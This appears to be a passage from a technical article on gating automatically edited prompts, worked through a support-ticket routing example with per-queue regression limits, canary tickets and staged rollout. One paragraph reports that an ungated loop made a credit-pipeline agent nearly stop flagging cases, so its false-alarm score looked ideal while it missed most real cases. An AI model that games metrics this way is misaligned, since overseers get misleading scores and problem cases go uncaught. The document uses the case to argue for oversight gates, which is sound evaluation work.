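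Eight fixes in a row give 25.6, which is enough to accept an edit. The payment rule's three fixes and one breakage on the validation tickets give only 1.7, so the loop would need more tickets to accept it. In a run with one large improvement available, PACE accepted only that one. When the available improvement was smaller, at 18 points, PACE gained 14 of them. Given Hu and Tang's results, such a strict test is better saved for the release decision.

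Checking more categories makes a false alarm more likely. If seven independent checks each have a 5% chance of rejecting a harmless edit, at least one will reject it 30% of the time. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) set stricter limits for each of seven metrics, which reduced their combined false alarm rate to 4.5%.

The categories also need to include failures to act. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tested a loop that adapts a credit-pipeline agent whose job includes flagging problem cases. Without a gate, the loop accepted 309 changes that increased the true error. In one setting, false alarms fell to the ideal level because the agent had almost stopped flagging, and it missed 79.7% of the cases it should have caught. With the gate, none of the 144 accepted changes was harmful.

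For the ticket company, the cost of a mistake could determine the gate:

| What the prompt does | Evidence needed for release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts tickets | A gain on 2,000 unused tickets, with no queue more than 3 points below its level at first release | The software |
| Writes replies | Better scores from staff who don't know which prompt wrote each reply, and no serious errors | A member of the support team |
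| Issues refunds | Payment records that match the decisions, and no wrongful refund in at least 59 different cases that deserve refusal | A manager, for every edit |

### One edit from proposal to release

The company has released a sorting prompt that contains the payment rule. In the next round, the training failures include several invoice questions that the runner sent to account. The editor drafts a new rule: "Send any ticket that mentions a card, a charge or an invoice to billing." It also adds an example with a real invoice number.

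A mechanical check finds that the number occurs in only one training ticket and rejects the draft. The editor removes the example. The second draft changes one instruction, contains no tool requests and keeps the three queue names unchanged, so it passes. A model from another company rates the rule as general and clear, and approves it.

On 200 validation tickets, the new prompt corrects 13 of the old prompt's errors and introduces 7 new ones, which raises accuracy from 74% to 77%. If the two prompts were equally accurate, chance alone would split 20 changes at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time. The search accepts the edit provisionally, and the old prompt stays in use.

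The release test uses 2,000 recent tickets that played no part in the search, with the queue that finally resolved each ticket as the answer. Two canary tickets run alongside them, and the runner fails both, as it should. The table shows this test and a later one of a revised rule:

| Queue | Tickets | First rule: fixed / broken | Change in points | Revised rule: fixed / broken | Change in points |
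|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 800 | 90 / 10 | +10.0 | 82 / 10 | +9.0 |
| Technical | 700 | 15 / 15 | 0.0 | 15 / 12 | +0.4 |
| Account | 500 | 5 / 45 | −8.0 | 10 / 15 | −1.0 |
| All | 2,000 | 110 / 70 | +2.0 | 107 / 37 | +3.5 |

The gate rejects the first rule because accuracy on account tickets falls by 8 points, well over the limit of 3. A gate based only on overall accuracy would accept the rule, since overall accuracy rises by 2 points and a split as uneven as 110 to 70 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

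The editor learns only that the edit failed and doesn't see the 2,000 tickets. Instead, the loop looks for training tickets that the model now gets wrong because of the new rule. It finds three from customers who wanted to replace the card saved in their profile. The account team handles those requests, which neither the editor nor the reviewing model could have known, so the editor adds an exception for them.

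The revised rule goes through the mechanical checks, the reviewer and the validation tickets again, then through a release test on 2,000 new tickets. Overall accuracy rises by 3.5 points. Accuracy on account tickets falls by 1 point, with a standard error of about 1 point, so a true loss of more than 3 points is unlikely, and the edit passes the gate.

The company first uses the new prompt for 400 of its 4,000 weekly tickets. One week's sample is too small to confirm a gain of 3.5 points, but it would reveal a serious fault, such as a reply format that the ticket software can't read. If nothing goes wrong, the company switches the remaining tickets to the new prompt and keeps the old one in case it has to switch back.
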